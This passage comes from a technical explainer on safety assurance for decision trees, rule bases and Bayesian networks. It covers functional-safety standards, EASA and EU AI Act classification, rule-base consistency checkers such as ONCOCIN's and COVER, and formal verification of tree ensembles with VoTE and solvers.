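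The 500-tree forest is probably Class II. With trees of depth 10, it can have up to 512,000 leaves, too many to justify one at a time. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees "quickly reach a complexity that defies understanding" in real applications. It suggests methods for producing a simpler tree that experts can review, including born-again trees, which condense an ensemble into one tree.

The text puts models into the difficult group when they are too complex "to be understood, analysed and verified". A forest may be too complex for people to understand even though a program can still prove a stated property of it. Such a proof is the kind of additional method that Class II requires. If the requirement cannot be stated in terms of the forest's inputs, or if no proof or test gives enough confidence, the forest could end up in Class III.

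**The rule base** is the easiest to place in Class I. When engineers set a model's parameters by hand, the model is likely to reflect their knowledge of the application, and TR 5469 assigns such cases to Class I. It gives logical calculi as an example of a simple enough model. The robot's five rules easily qualify. A rule base of several thousand rules written by twenty people might not, because nobody may be able to predict what the rules do together. The case for Class I would then be only as strong as the checks on the whole set.

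The classes also apply to parts of a system, so the code that adds up a forest's votes can be Class I even if the forest itself is Class II. A tree's readability is therefore not grounds for approving its library or compiler, and ordinary software can still be assessed when it is used with a forest.

A team with a Class II forest can also change the level by writing one conventional rule, "if *d* ≤ 1.0 and *v* ≥ 0.8, stop", that overrides the forest. The rule would then be the safety function, and the forest would drop to level C, since a bad forest would mainly make the rule act more often. Egawa and Mariani list this kind of supervision among the report's design patterns, along with a conventional backup and redundant models with voting. But the whole safety case would then depend on the rule, and this one would act far too late at the robot's top speed.

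### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 will build these classes into the standard. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a consultation page from the British standards body BSI, gives the draft scope of Part 1. The scope covers software of technology class I directly, and class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. The standard would then treat a small decision tree that qualified for class I as ordinary software, even if its developer called it AI.

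This makes TS 22440 important for forests. A technical specification can set requirements, whereas the existing document is a technical report, which only provides information. Under the draft, the developer of a class II forest needs both IEC 61508 and TS 22440.

The drafts are inconsistent about class III. Part 1 omits it from the sentence on which algorithms the standard covers, but the draft scope of Part 3, also published by BSI, names classes II and III together in a sentence that seems to be missing words. Read literally, that sentence would extend the software requirements to technology for which, according to TR 5469, no adequate methods were known. It is more likely a drafting error, and the final text should settle the question. The Albanian standards body, DPS, lists the final draft of Part 3 as registered for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The 2010 edition applies until the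 new one appears.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, divides AI by how it works. Soudain, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 presentation by the head of the agency's AI programme, defines the categories:

- **Machine learning** covers algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. Learned trees and forests belong here, and so do neural networks.
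- **Logic- and knowledge-based approaches** solve problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. Expert systems are the named example.
- **Statistical approaches** fit predetermined equations to data, as in Bayesian estimation.
- **Hybrid AI** mixes any of these. A rule base that uses a forest's prediction as one of its facts would qualify.

The robot's tree and its rule base give the same output at every point, yet they fall into different categories. The difference matters in practice because Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper (EASA, March 2024) applies only to machine learning. The paper is guidance for preparing an approval and is not yet binding regulation.

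The central idea for trained models is learning assurance. In ordinary development assurance, engineers look for mistakes in how requirements were turned into code. In learning assurance, they also look for mistakes in the data and the training process, to show that the trained model is robust and works well enough on new inputs. This largely overlaps with the data, learning and verification stages of AMLAS, and a small tree saves effort mainly in verification.

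EASA also classifies applications by how much authority they leave to people. Level 1 assists a human, level 2 is human-AI teaming, and level 3 is advanced automation. Issue 2 covers levels 1 and 2, so it could apply to a decision tree that suggests a descent rate to a controller, but not to the same tree acting without human oversight. The usage levels in TR 5469 instead depend on whether the AI is part of the safety function.

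The restriction to machine learning is awkward because EASA reports that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based methods in response to strict aviation safety rules. The AI guidance does not cover a company that chooses written rules because they are easier to certify. The company can argue that its rules are conventional software, but this argument is strong for a short list of rules and weaker for a large knowledge base with a complicated inference engine.

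EASA intends to widen the scope in later issues until it covers all four categories. Soudain already describes the problems more broadly, listing the difficulty of keeping a complete specification "through data and knowledge". Including knowledge is sensible, because a missing rule can leave a specification incomplete just as a missing record can. The slides also mention a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, that would turn guidance into rules.

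### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law that applies to a model only if it counts as AI. EASA took its categories from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods and statistical methods in an annex. The final Act dropped that list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system does not have to be able to adapt after deployment, so a decision tree that stays fixed can still meet the definition.

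Learned decision trees, random forests and boosted trees normally count as AI systems, because an algorithm inferred their thresholds from data. Size is not a criterion in the definition, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some very simple systems, such as one that always predicts a historical average.

Rule systems are harder to classify under the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that merely execute operations automatically using rules defined only by people. But it includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge, and the guidelines give the example of an early medical expert system that draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. People wrote all five of the robot's rules, which suggests exclusion, but the engine also derives a new fact, that the approach is fast, and reasons from it, which suggests inclusion. The more natural reading seems to be that the Act excludes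 five fixed rules but includes a diagnostic system with hundreds. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

AI systems are subject to few duties unless their use is high-risk, which includes certain safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A readable decision tree shortens the documentation but removes none of these duties. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

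The Act's high-risk requirements reach a train's safety software indirectly. Under *Article 106*, the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain later measures under the railway interoperability directive. A developer who wants to put a learned tree on a train today has to deal first with the "not recommended" entry in EN 50716.

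## Checking the rules of a knowledge-based system

A developer who wants an assessor to treat a rule base as ordinary software has to show that the rules work together. People cannot reliably find contradictions and gaps by reading a large rule base, so researchers have written programs that look for them since 1982.

### The faults, and how a table exposes them

Suppose that a new engineer rewrites the robot's rules from scratch. The engineer calls a distance near up to 0.5 metres, middle up to 2.0 metres and far beyond that. An approach is slow up to 1.0 metre per second and fast above it. The new rules are:

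- **A:** If the obstacle is near, stop.
- **B:** If the obstacle is near and the approach is fast, stop.
- **C:** If the obstacle is at middle distance and the approach is fast, stop.
- **D:** If the approach is fast and the obstacle is at middle distance, stop.
- **E:** If the approach is slow, continue.

Three distances and two speeds make six situations, and a table can list the rules that apply in each:

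| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | A: stop, E: continue | E: continue | E: continue |
| Fast | A: stop, B: stop | C: stop, D: stop | no rule |

Rules A and E contradict each other when the obstacle is near and the approach is slow. Rule A subsumes rule B, which adds nothing because it reaches the same conclusion under an extra condition. Rules C and D are redundant because they are the same rule with its conditions in a different order. A fast approach to a far obstacle is a missing case.

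Circular chains and unreachable conclusions don't appear in this table because they depend on how one rule feeds another. For example, the rules "if a collision is near, the path is blocked" and "if the path is blocked, a collision is near" form a circle, so neither can fire unless a sensor supplies one of the facts. An unreachable conclusion can come from mismatched words. If one rule concludes that the approach is "rapid" and all the others check for "fast", the first rule has no effect and the others never fire.

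A second kind of table exposes these faults. It has a row and a column for every rule, with a mark wherever the conclusion of the row's rule is a condition of the column's rule. A circular chain is a path of marks that returns to its starting point. The "rapid" rule has an empty row, which is suspicious because "rapid" is not one of the robot's final outputs.

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) calls all of these faults anomalies, meaning symptoms of probable errors. The engineer may have typed rule D twice by accident, and then deleting the duplicate is enough. But the duplicate may instead be a rule the robot needs that is missing its condition about wet floors, and deleting it would remove the only sign of that error. Only someone who knows the robot can tell which of these happened once a program has found the duplicate.

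### The check of ONCOCIN

The rule checker for ONCOCIN was the first program of this kind, as far as Preece could establish in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. ONCOCIN was a rule-based system at Stanford University that advised physicians on treating cancer patients who were following experimental protocols. One of its rules applied to every drug in two named chemotherapies. If a treatment cycle had just restarted after an interruption, and the patient's blood counts did not warrant a lower dose, the rule set the dose at 75 per cent of the previous one.

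Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), wanted a check that could run before the rest of the system was ready. They also pointed out that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. Their program works in four steps:

1. It groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy.
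2. It collects every condition that the rules in a group use.
3. It builds a table with an entry for each combination of values of those conditions.
4. It flags the combinations where rules conflict or repeat each other, and those with no rule.

Their worked example is the dose of cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. Seven rules set this dose, using three conditions: whether the blood counts are acceptable, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. That makes eight combinations. The program found nothing wrong with the four in which the blood counts were acceptable, but it flagged all four of the others:

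| Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since radiation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a lower dose | First | Yes | Rules 67 and 667 are redundant |
| Call for a lower dose | First | No | No rule |
| Call for a lower dose | Later | Yes | Rules 69 and 600 conflict |
| Call for a lower dose | Later | No | No rule |

Rule 600 gives the previous dose, up to a limit of 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 69 also lowers the dose because of the blood counts. If the previous dose was 250 and the counts called for a cut to 75 per cent, rule 600 would give 250 and rule 69 would give 187.5. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the conflict would have made the patient's dose depend on the order in which it tried the rules. The check followed a recent edit of the rules, so patients may not have received these doses.

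The program also has to recognise apparent conflicts that are harmless. Rules 76 and 80 give different doses for one of the combinations with acceptable counts, but rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed.

Suwa and colleagues regard only conflicts between rules as certain errors. Redundant rules do no harm in a system that stops at the first success, unless somebody changes one copy and forgets the other. A system that adds up evidence, though, will count the same evidence twice if a rule is duplicated. An expert may also have included a subsumed rule deliberately, to give a conclusion a little more weight in special cases. A missing rule may not be an error either, because some combinations of conditions cannot occur. The later book chapter *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* gives the example of pregnant males. The program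 therefore shows its findings to an expert, who decides which are real errors.

While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, mostly because somebody had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. One suggested rule had a meaningless combination of conditions, and while discussing it the team realised that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single variable. Suwa and colleagues do not report the number of faults, so their account is good evidence that the method was useful but does not show how much it missed.

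### Following chains of rules

The ONCOCIN tables can grow quickly, because *p* conditions with *m* possible values each have *m*^*p* combinations. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million. ONCOCIN's contexts kept its tables small, but contexts do not do this for every rule base. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 per cent of the rules set the same quantity and would have ended up in one table.

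CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, needed less computation because it compared rules in pairs. For 500 rules, it makes 124,750 comparisons, which is easy for a computer. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists ten kinds of fault that CHECK looks for. These include circular chains and unreachable conclusions, which the ONCOCIN checker did not cover, as well as unnecessary conditions and values that are not allowed.

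CHECK is weaker at finding missing cases. Its first description, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), listed "missing rules" among its targets, but the program looks for values that no rule mentions. It would give a warning if no rule mentioned "far" or "fast". In the new engineer's rules, E covers far obstacles without naming them, so a warning about "far" would at best hint at a missing rule. If another rule mentioned "far" together with "slow", every value would appear somewhere and CHECK would give no warning, although a fast approach to a far obstacle would still have no rule.

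Comparing pairs can also miss a contradiction that runs through a chain. Consider three more rules for the robot:

- If the speed is above 1.0, the approach is fast.
- If the approach is fast, stop.
- If the speed is above 1.0 and the load is fragile, continue.

The rules that conclude "stop" and "continue" have different conditions, so CHECK does not report a conflict. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, would detect the conflict. For each conclusion, it works out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. "Stop" requires only a speed above 1.0 metres per second, and "continue" requires the same speed and a fragile load. At 1.4 metres per second with a fragile load, the robot would receive both instructions.

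Following chains of rules takes much more computing. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as *b*^*d*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average number of rules in a chain. With an average of three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. Their checker, COVER, traced the chains in four of five knowledge bases from real applications in minutes, and took hours for the largest. The method was therefore practical on early-1990s computers, at least for knowledge bases of these sizes.

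A checker also has to identify statements that cannot both be true. It can detect without help that "male" and "not male" are incompatible, but somebody has to declare that "male" and "pregnant" are. EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, accepted such declarations and lists of synonyms. With "rapid" and "fast" listed as synonyms, it could have connected the robot's mismatched rules. Lockheed hoped that EVA would check any knowledge-based system in any language, but only partly achieved this and later stopped developing EVA.

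All these tools examine the rules and assume that the inference engine behaves in a particular way. Engineers can therefore check the rules and the engine separately, but the results hold only if the engine behaves as the tool's checks require. For example, a rule base may contain a general rule and a more specific one, and rely on the engine to try the specific one first. Replacing the engine with one that tries the general rule first can change the system's answer, even though the rules are the same.

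### How many faults the checkers find

Preece, in *Building the Right System Right* (1998), could find only five studies of how well these methods work. In one, from the University of Minnesota, researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing and compared a simple rule checker with two ways of choosing test cases. Structure-based testing chooses cases that exercise every part of the system, while function-based testing chooses them from the requirements. The faults came from three phases of development, and each method found a different share of them:

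| Phase in which the fault arose | Rule checker | Structure-based testing | Function-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Design | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| Implementation | 19% | 74% | 62% |

The checker did badly, but the conditions of the comparison favoured testing. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rare in industry, and the checker could only compare pairs of rules. The study also did not record whether the checker caught faults that the tests missed, which matters more than the overall result to a team that can use both.

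A study at Concordia University in Montreal applied a more capable checker, COVER, to four systems that other people had built for real applications. In DISPLAN, a health-care planning system in operational use, COVER found 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 circular chains among 405 rules and similar items. In a fault-diagnosis system more than twice that size, it found only 10 conflicts and 7 redundancies. Some of these anomalies were presumably harmless, but Preece reports that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system.

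The American company SAIC compared automatic checkers with reading by hand on two systems for nuclear power. The checkers helped both developers and subject experts find planted faults, and reading by hand proved unreliable. Yet a survey of business developers had found that reading by hand was the most common method. The University of Savoie study, which used three copies of a 207-rule aerospace system with planted faults, supports combining several methods, though three copies are too few for firm statistics. No study covered formal proof. In a safety case, this evidence justifies running a checker, but not the claim that a rule base which passes is free of faults.

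### Consistent, complete and still wrong

These checks would find almost nothing wrong with the robot's original five rules. The rules contain no contradiction, circular chain or unreachable conclusion, and they give an output for every situation. A checker might report that a close, fast obstacle triggers two separate reasons to stop, which is harmless. But the rules give the same outputs as the robot's decision tree, so they break the safety requirement for the same inputs.

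The rule base seems complete because of its last rule, "if no rule has concluded 'stop', continue". This default fills every gap, including those nobody has thought about. If an engineer removes it and rebuilds the table, the empty cells are the situations in which the robot drives on only because no rule stops it. Changing the default to "stop" would make forgotten cases safer, but the robot would then need explicit rules for when it may move.

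ONCOCIN's default for cytoxan was to raise the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre. Two of the four combinations with acceptable blood counts relied on this default alone. The protocol may have required exactly this increase, but checking the rules for consistency and completeness cannot show whether it did. Rules can pass both checks even if the specialist was wrong or the engineer who wrote down the specialist's knowledge misunderstood it.

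Preece uses the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification, which means checking whether a team is "building the system right", and validation, which means checking whether it is "building the right system". A rule base can match its specification completely and still be unsafe if the specification leaves out a danger.

A checker can find more problems if engineers give it the requirement as well as the rules. EVA had a component for proving that a rule base never violates a stated condition. For the robot, the condition would be its safety requirement, and a checker that handles numerical ranges would find the unsafe corner. But it would not detect that the requirement itself is too weak at the robot's top speed.

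### Early proposals for assurance

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, starts from the software engineer David Parnas's observation that a rule-based system's rules tend to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate when they come from studying people. Developers then add a rule for each case that the old ones do not handle, until nobody can predict what the program will do. Rushby concludes that such software should not be used in many of the places where it could do good unless there is compelling evidence that it can be trusted.

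Rushby first reviews the methods of gathering that evidence for conventional software, then considers how well they apply to AI. Besides anomaly detection, the report covers mathematical proof, structured reviews, sensitivity analysis and comparison with human experts, including how to keep the judges unbiased. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) followed the report with a formal definition of consistency for expert systems. This definition was needed, since Rushby had criticised EVA's definitions as ad hoc.

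Rushby also separates the minimum that a system must achieve from what its users would like it to achieve. Preece illustrates this with a program that plans how to load vehicles. The program must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the operators, and its users might also want 90 per cent of its plans to come within 15 per cent of the best possible. The minimum requirement is the one that matters for safety, and it is often easier to state precisely, since it does not require a definition of the best possible load.

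One of the conventional methods is to predict reliability from the failures seen so far. In the model that Rushby describes, the rate of failure falls steadily as programmers find and repair faults:

$$\lambda(\mu) = \lambda_0\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\nu_0}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial failure rate, $\mu$ is the number of failures so far and $\nu_0$ is the total number expected. Rushby's example is a program with 90 faults, in which each failure leads on average to the removal of 0.9 faults, so that 100 failures are expected in all. If it starts at 10 failures per hour of computing time, it should be down to 5 after the first 50 failures.

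The model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure in a given period. That is doubtful for a rule base, because some rules apply every day and others almost never. The conflict over cytoxan could affect only patients with one combination of conditions, so a long run without failures would be weak evidence that the rules had no such conflict. The model also needs failure data, which a team can collect in a simulator but should not collect from patients.

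In *Safe and Sound*, Fox and Das (2000) took a different approach, in which the system also reasons about hazards while it runs. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) describes the book as combining ideas from knowledge-based systems and software engineering with methods from logic programming and AI planning.

For example, the robot's ordinary rules conclude "stop" when there is an obstacle ahead. Before braking, the robot applies a second set of rules to check what could go wrong, and finds that its load is tall and could topple. It might then brake more gently, if it has room, or sound a warning. This reasoning can weigh one danger against another, whereas a fixed guard rule imposes the same response whenever its condition holds.

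This helps with situations too varied for the designers to list one by one, but not with a hazard that nobody has described to the system. If no rule mentions toppling, the robot will brake hard and tip its load, no matter how thorough its reasoning is. The hazard rules are also a knowledge base and can have contradictions and gaps, so somebody has to check them too.

### Bayesian networks

The checkers described so far mostly assume that a rule either applies or does not. A Bayesian network handles uncertain knowledge with probabilities. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

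For a simple case, suppose that a person is in the robot's path 10 per cent of the time. The sensor reports an obstacle in 90 per cent of those cases, and in 5 per cent of cases when nobody is there. After a report, the probability that a person is present is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.67.$$

If the robot stops whenever this probability is above 0.6, it stops here.

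Several faults found in rule bases cannot occur in a properly formed network. Its arrows cannot form a circle, so it has no circular chains. Each table has exactly one set of probabilities for every combination, and each set adds up to 1, so no entries are missing or contradictory. A program can check all of this quickly, but this reveals very little about whether the probabilities are right. For example, if the sensor's true rate of false reports is 10 per cent rather than 5, the answer falls to 0.5 and, under the same policy, the robot should continue.

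Double counting can still happen when the diagram lacks an arrow. Suppose the robot has two sensors behind the same dusty window, and the network treats their errors as independent. Two reports then raise the probability of a person to about 0.97. If the second sensor always repeats the first one's mistakes, its report adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.67. Redundant rules cause the same error in systems that add up evidence, but here a program has no duplicate to find, so an engineer has to know that the sensors share a window.

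Douthwaite and Kelly have proposed an assurance lifecycle for Bayesian networks in safety-critical systems. Their example is a network for intensive-care alarms, with 37 variables and about 500 parameters. A single table of all the combinations would have about 137 billion entries, even if each variable had only two values. A clinical team could realistically review 500 parameters one at a time and test which of them change an alarm when shifted slightly. The team would also have to examine the arrows missing from the network, since each missing arrow is a claim that two variables do not directly affect each other.

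### What goes wrong in hospitals

Hospitals use rules to remind doctors about tests and warn them about drugs, in what is known as clinical decision support. Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

- An alert to monitor the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped working after another system changed its internal code for the drug.
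- An alert about lead screening for children stopped after somebody edited the rule by mistake.
- An upgrade of the records software set off many false alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug classification made an alert suggest drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced malfunctions at least once a year. The true shares could be lower, because people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to reply, but the problem is not confined to one hospital.

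The amiodarone alert had a dead-end condition, in CHECK's terminology, because it tested for a code that no longer occurred. The rule itself had not changed, and a check before release would have correctly passed it. A checker could have found the fault only if it had the other system's current list of codes and somebody had run it again after the change.

In a later study (2018), Wright and colleagues analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in the idea behind it and the introduction of new terms or concepts. Most malfunctions were found because users reported them. User reports work reasonably well for false alerts, which annoy people, but much less well for alerts that have stopped appearing, because a doctor who has never seen an alert has no reason to notice its absence.

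## Proving that a tree ensemble meets a requirement

Formal verification checks a model against its requirement for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only a sample. A program can often do this for tree models.

### Checking the robot's tree

The robot's requirement, to stop whenever *d* ≤ 1.0 and *v* ≥ 0.8, describes a box of inputs, just as each leaf region does. To find where two boxes overlap, a program takes each input in turn and keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. If these limits leave no possible value for some input, the boxes do not overlap. For the robot's four leaves, the results are:

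| Leaf region | Output | Overlap with the requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* ≤ 0.5 | stop | *d* ≤ 0.5, *v* ≥ 0.8 | correct |
| *d* > 0.5, *v* ≤ 1.0 | continue | 0.5 < *d* ≤ 1.0, 0.8 ≤ *v* ≤ 1.0 | violation |
| 0.5 < *d* ≤ 2.0, *v* > 1.0 | stop | 0.5 < *d* ≤ 1.0, *v* > 1.0 | correct |
| *d* > 2.0, *v* > 1.0 | continue | none | no effect |

The second overlap is the tree's faulty corner. Any point in it, such as *d* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9, is a counterexample, meaning an input for which the requirement fails.

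An engineer can repair the tree by lowering its speed threshold from 1.0 to 0.7. The leaf for slow approaches then ends at 0.7 and no longer reaches the requirement's box, which starts at 0.8. The third leaf, which outputs "stop", now extends over all speeds above 0.7 at distances from 0.5 to 2.0 metres. Together with the first leaf, it covers the whole box, so the tree meets its requirement.

A threshold of exactly 0.8 would violate the requirement, because the test *v* ≤ 0.8 sends a speed of 0.8 to "continue" and the requirement includes that speed. Random tests would almost certainly miss the failing inputs, which would form a line with no area. If the test were *v* < 0.8, the requirement would hold.

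The repair makes the robot stop in 33 per cent of the rectangle instead of 30. It may also make the tree misclassify some of the logged records, because the three that the slow leaf is based on all lie between 0.5 and 2.0 metres, and the repaired tree is wrong about any of these with a speed above 0.7.

The work of checking a single tree grows in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of inputs. A tree with 1,024 leaves and 20 inputs needs about 20,000 comparisons, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

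### Why several trees are harder

Suppose that the robot instead uses three boosted trees with one test each, and stops when their sum is above zero:

- Tree 1 contributes −0.3 if *v* ≤ 1.5, and +0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 2 contributes +0.5 if *v* ≤ 2.0, and −0.2 otherwise.
- Tree 3 contributes +0.1 if *d* ≤ 1.5, and −0.5 otherwise.

There are eight combinations of leaves. Two are impossible because a speed cannot be at most 1.5 and also above 2.0. Inside the requirement's box the distance is at most 1.0, so tree 3 always contributes +0.1, and three regions remain:

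| Speed | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| above 1.5, up to 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| above 2.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Every sum is positive, so the requirement holds. Checking the trees one at a time could not have shown this, because two of them each have a leaf that favours continuing.

An ensemble of *B* trees of depth *D* can have up to 2^(*D*·*B*) combinations of leaves. For 25 trees of depth 20, that is 2^500, or about 10^150, and a program has to compute which of them are empty.

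No known method avoids this growth in every case. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input can push an ensemble's sum above zero, which they called the evasion problem. With the signs reversed, this is the question of whether the robot can fail to stop. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running it through the trees, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. This is the worst case, though, and many ensembles that engineers train are much easier to check.

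### Enumerating the regions that exist

The most direct method is to visit every combination of leaves that some input can reach. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built a tool for this called VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles). It works as follows:

1. Start with the box of inputs to check and a running total of zero.
2. Split the box along the first tree's leaf regions, and add each leaf's value to the total for its piece.
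3. Split each piece again along the next tree's regions, and drop any piece that is empty.
4. After the last tree, convert the total into the model's output and compare it with the requirement. If the output violates the requirement, report the piece as a counterexample.

For the three boosted trees, tree 1 splits the box at a speed of 1.5. All speeds in the slower piece are below 2.0, so tree 2 does not split it, which rules out the impossible combination. In a large ensemble, finding an empty piece early eliminates every combination of later leaves that would have followed it. VoTE therefore explores the smaller piece first, since it is more likely to become empty soon. In one case study, this made VoTE roughly 3 to 12 times faster than always starting with the left or the right branch.

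VoTE also has a shortcut for requirements that limit the output to a range. It adds up the lowest leaf value in each tree, which requires checking each leaf only once. The true total can never be lower than this sum, so the sum can prove that a requirement holds. For the robot, the sum is −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4. This is below zero, so it doesn't prove the requirement, but it combines two leaves that no input reaches together. A requirement may still hold when the shortcut fails to prove it, so VoTE then falls back on enumeration.

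A method called abstraction and refinement instead improves the rough bound only where needed. If a program splits the robot's box at a speed of 1.5 and bounds each half separately, the slower half has a minimum of +0.3 and the faster half a minimum of +0.7. Both are positive, so the proof needs only two pieces, while enumeration needed three regions. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani planned to combine their shortcut and their exact method in this way.

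The argument for the shortcut appears to have a gap. It assumes that raising the trees' totals can never lower any final output. That is true for a forest, which only divides the totals by the number of trees. The paper also applies the assumption to softmax, a formula that turns totals into probabilities that add up to 1, but there it fails. If two classes both have totals of 0, each has a probability of 0.5, and raising the second total to 1 lowers the first probability to 0.27. The reported results do not seem to be affected, because VoTE used its exact method for the boosted models.

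### VoTE's case studies

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on two tasks using an ordinary desktop computer. The first was to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, from six inputs such as relative position and speed. They trained the models for this task on 30,000 simulated situations. The second was to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels.

They mainly verified robustness. For each of 3,000 test situations in the collision task, VoTE checked whether the prediction stayed correct when every input changed by up to 0.05, on scales that mostly ran from 0 to 1. For each digit, it checked tiny changes of brightness within a window of 5 by 5 pixels, moving the window across the image. Some of the results were:

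| Task and model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robust test cases | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, forest | 20 | 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Collision, forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
| Collision, forest trained with added noise | 25 | 20 | 93.7% | 32.7% | 15 hours |
| Collision, boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 9 minutes |
| Digits, forest | 25 | 20 | 96.4% | 83.7% | 26 minutes |
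| Digits, boosted trees | 300 | 5 | 95.7% | 68.6% | 26 minutes |

The most accurate collision forest in the original experiment was robust in fewer than a third of the test cases, which its accuracy score would not have shown. The number of trees and their maximum depth are a poor guide to verification time. Two forests each had 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20, but noisy training data gave the second one fuller branches, and it took about 21 times as long to check.

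These proofs cover only inputs near the test cases. Robustness cannot hold everywhere in a useful classifier, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different outputs, however close they are. The proof for the robot's repaired tree covers its entire requirement, which makes it more useful in a safety case.

Full enumeration soon became infeasible with many inputs. On the digit task, VoTE could list all the regions for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. Trees that choose among six inputs often test the same ones, so many combinations of their leaves are impossible. Trees that choose among 784 pixels share far fewer inputs, so most combinations remain possible. The robustness check was feasible because the small windows let only 25 pixels vary at a time.

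VoTE also checked that every predicted probability lay between 0 and 1. The shortcut proved this for the forests in a fraction of a second. This is good evidence that the shortcut is fast, but not that the forests are safe, since an average of numbers between 0 and 1 always lies in that range. The boosted models needed the exact method, which took up to 2.4 hours on the collision task and was not feasible on the digit task.

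### Using a general-purpose solver

Engineers can also translate the trees into equations and use an existing solver. Kantchelian and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum when some variables must be whole numbers. For the robot, let *a* be 1 if *v* ≤ 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if *v* ≤ 2.0 and 0 otherwise. Within the requirement's box, the problem is:

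$$\min\; 0.7 - 1.1a + 0.7b \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le b, \quad a, b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The condition *a* ≤ *b* expresses the fact that a speed of at most 1.5 is also at most 2.0. The minimum is +0.3, at *a* = *b* = 1, so the requirement holds. Without that condition, the solver could set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and get the same misleading −0.4 as the shortcut. Deeper trees also need variables for their leaves, with constraints that link each leaf to the tests on its path.

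The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives a bound. If the bound does not settle the question, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and solves both smaller problems. It may have to repeat this many times, but when it finishes, the answer is exact apart from rounding error.

Kantchelian and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that alters its classification. A safety requirement usually involves a simpler question, whether any violation exists within a stated range. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) similarly notes that fixing the size of the change in advance can make the robustness problem much easier.

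Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic with arithmetic. The engineer gives the solver the definitions of the trees and the conditions *d* ≤ 1.0, *v* ≥ 0.8 and sum ≤ 0. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, they are a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the requirement holds. This method is also exact, and it can handle requirements that are awkward to write as a box, such as a limit on a combination of inputs.

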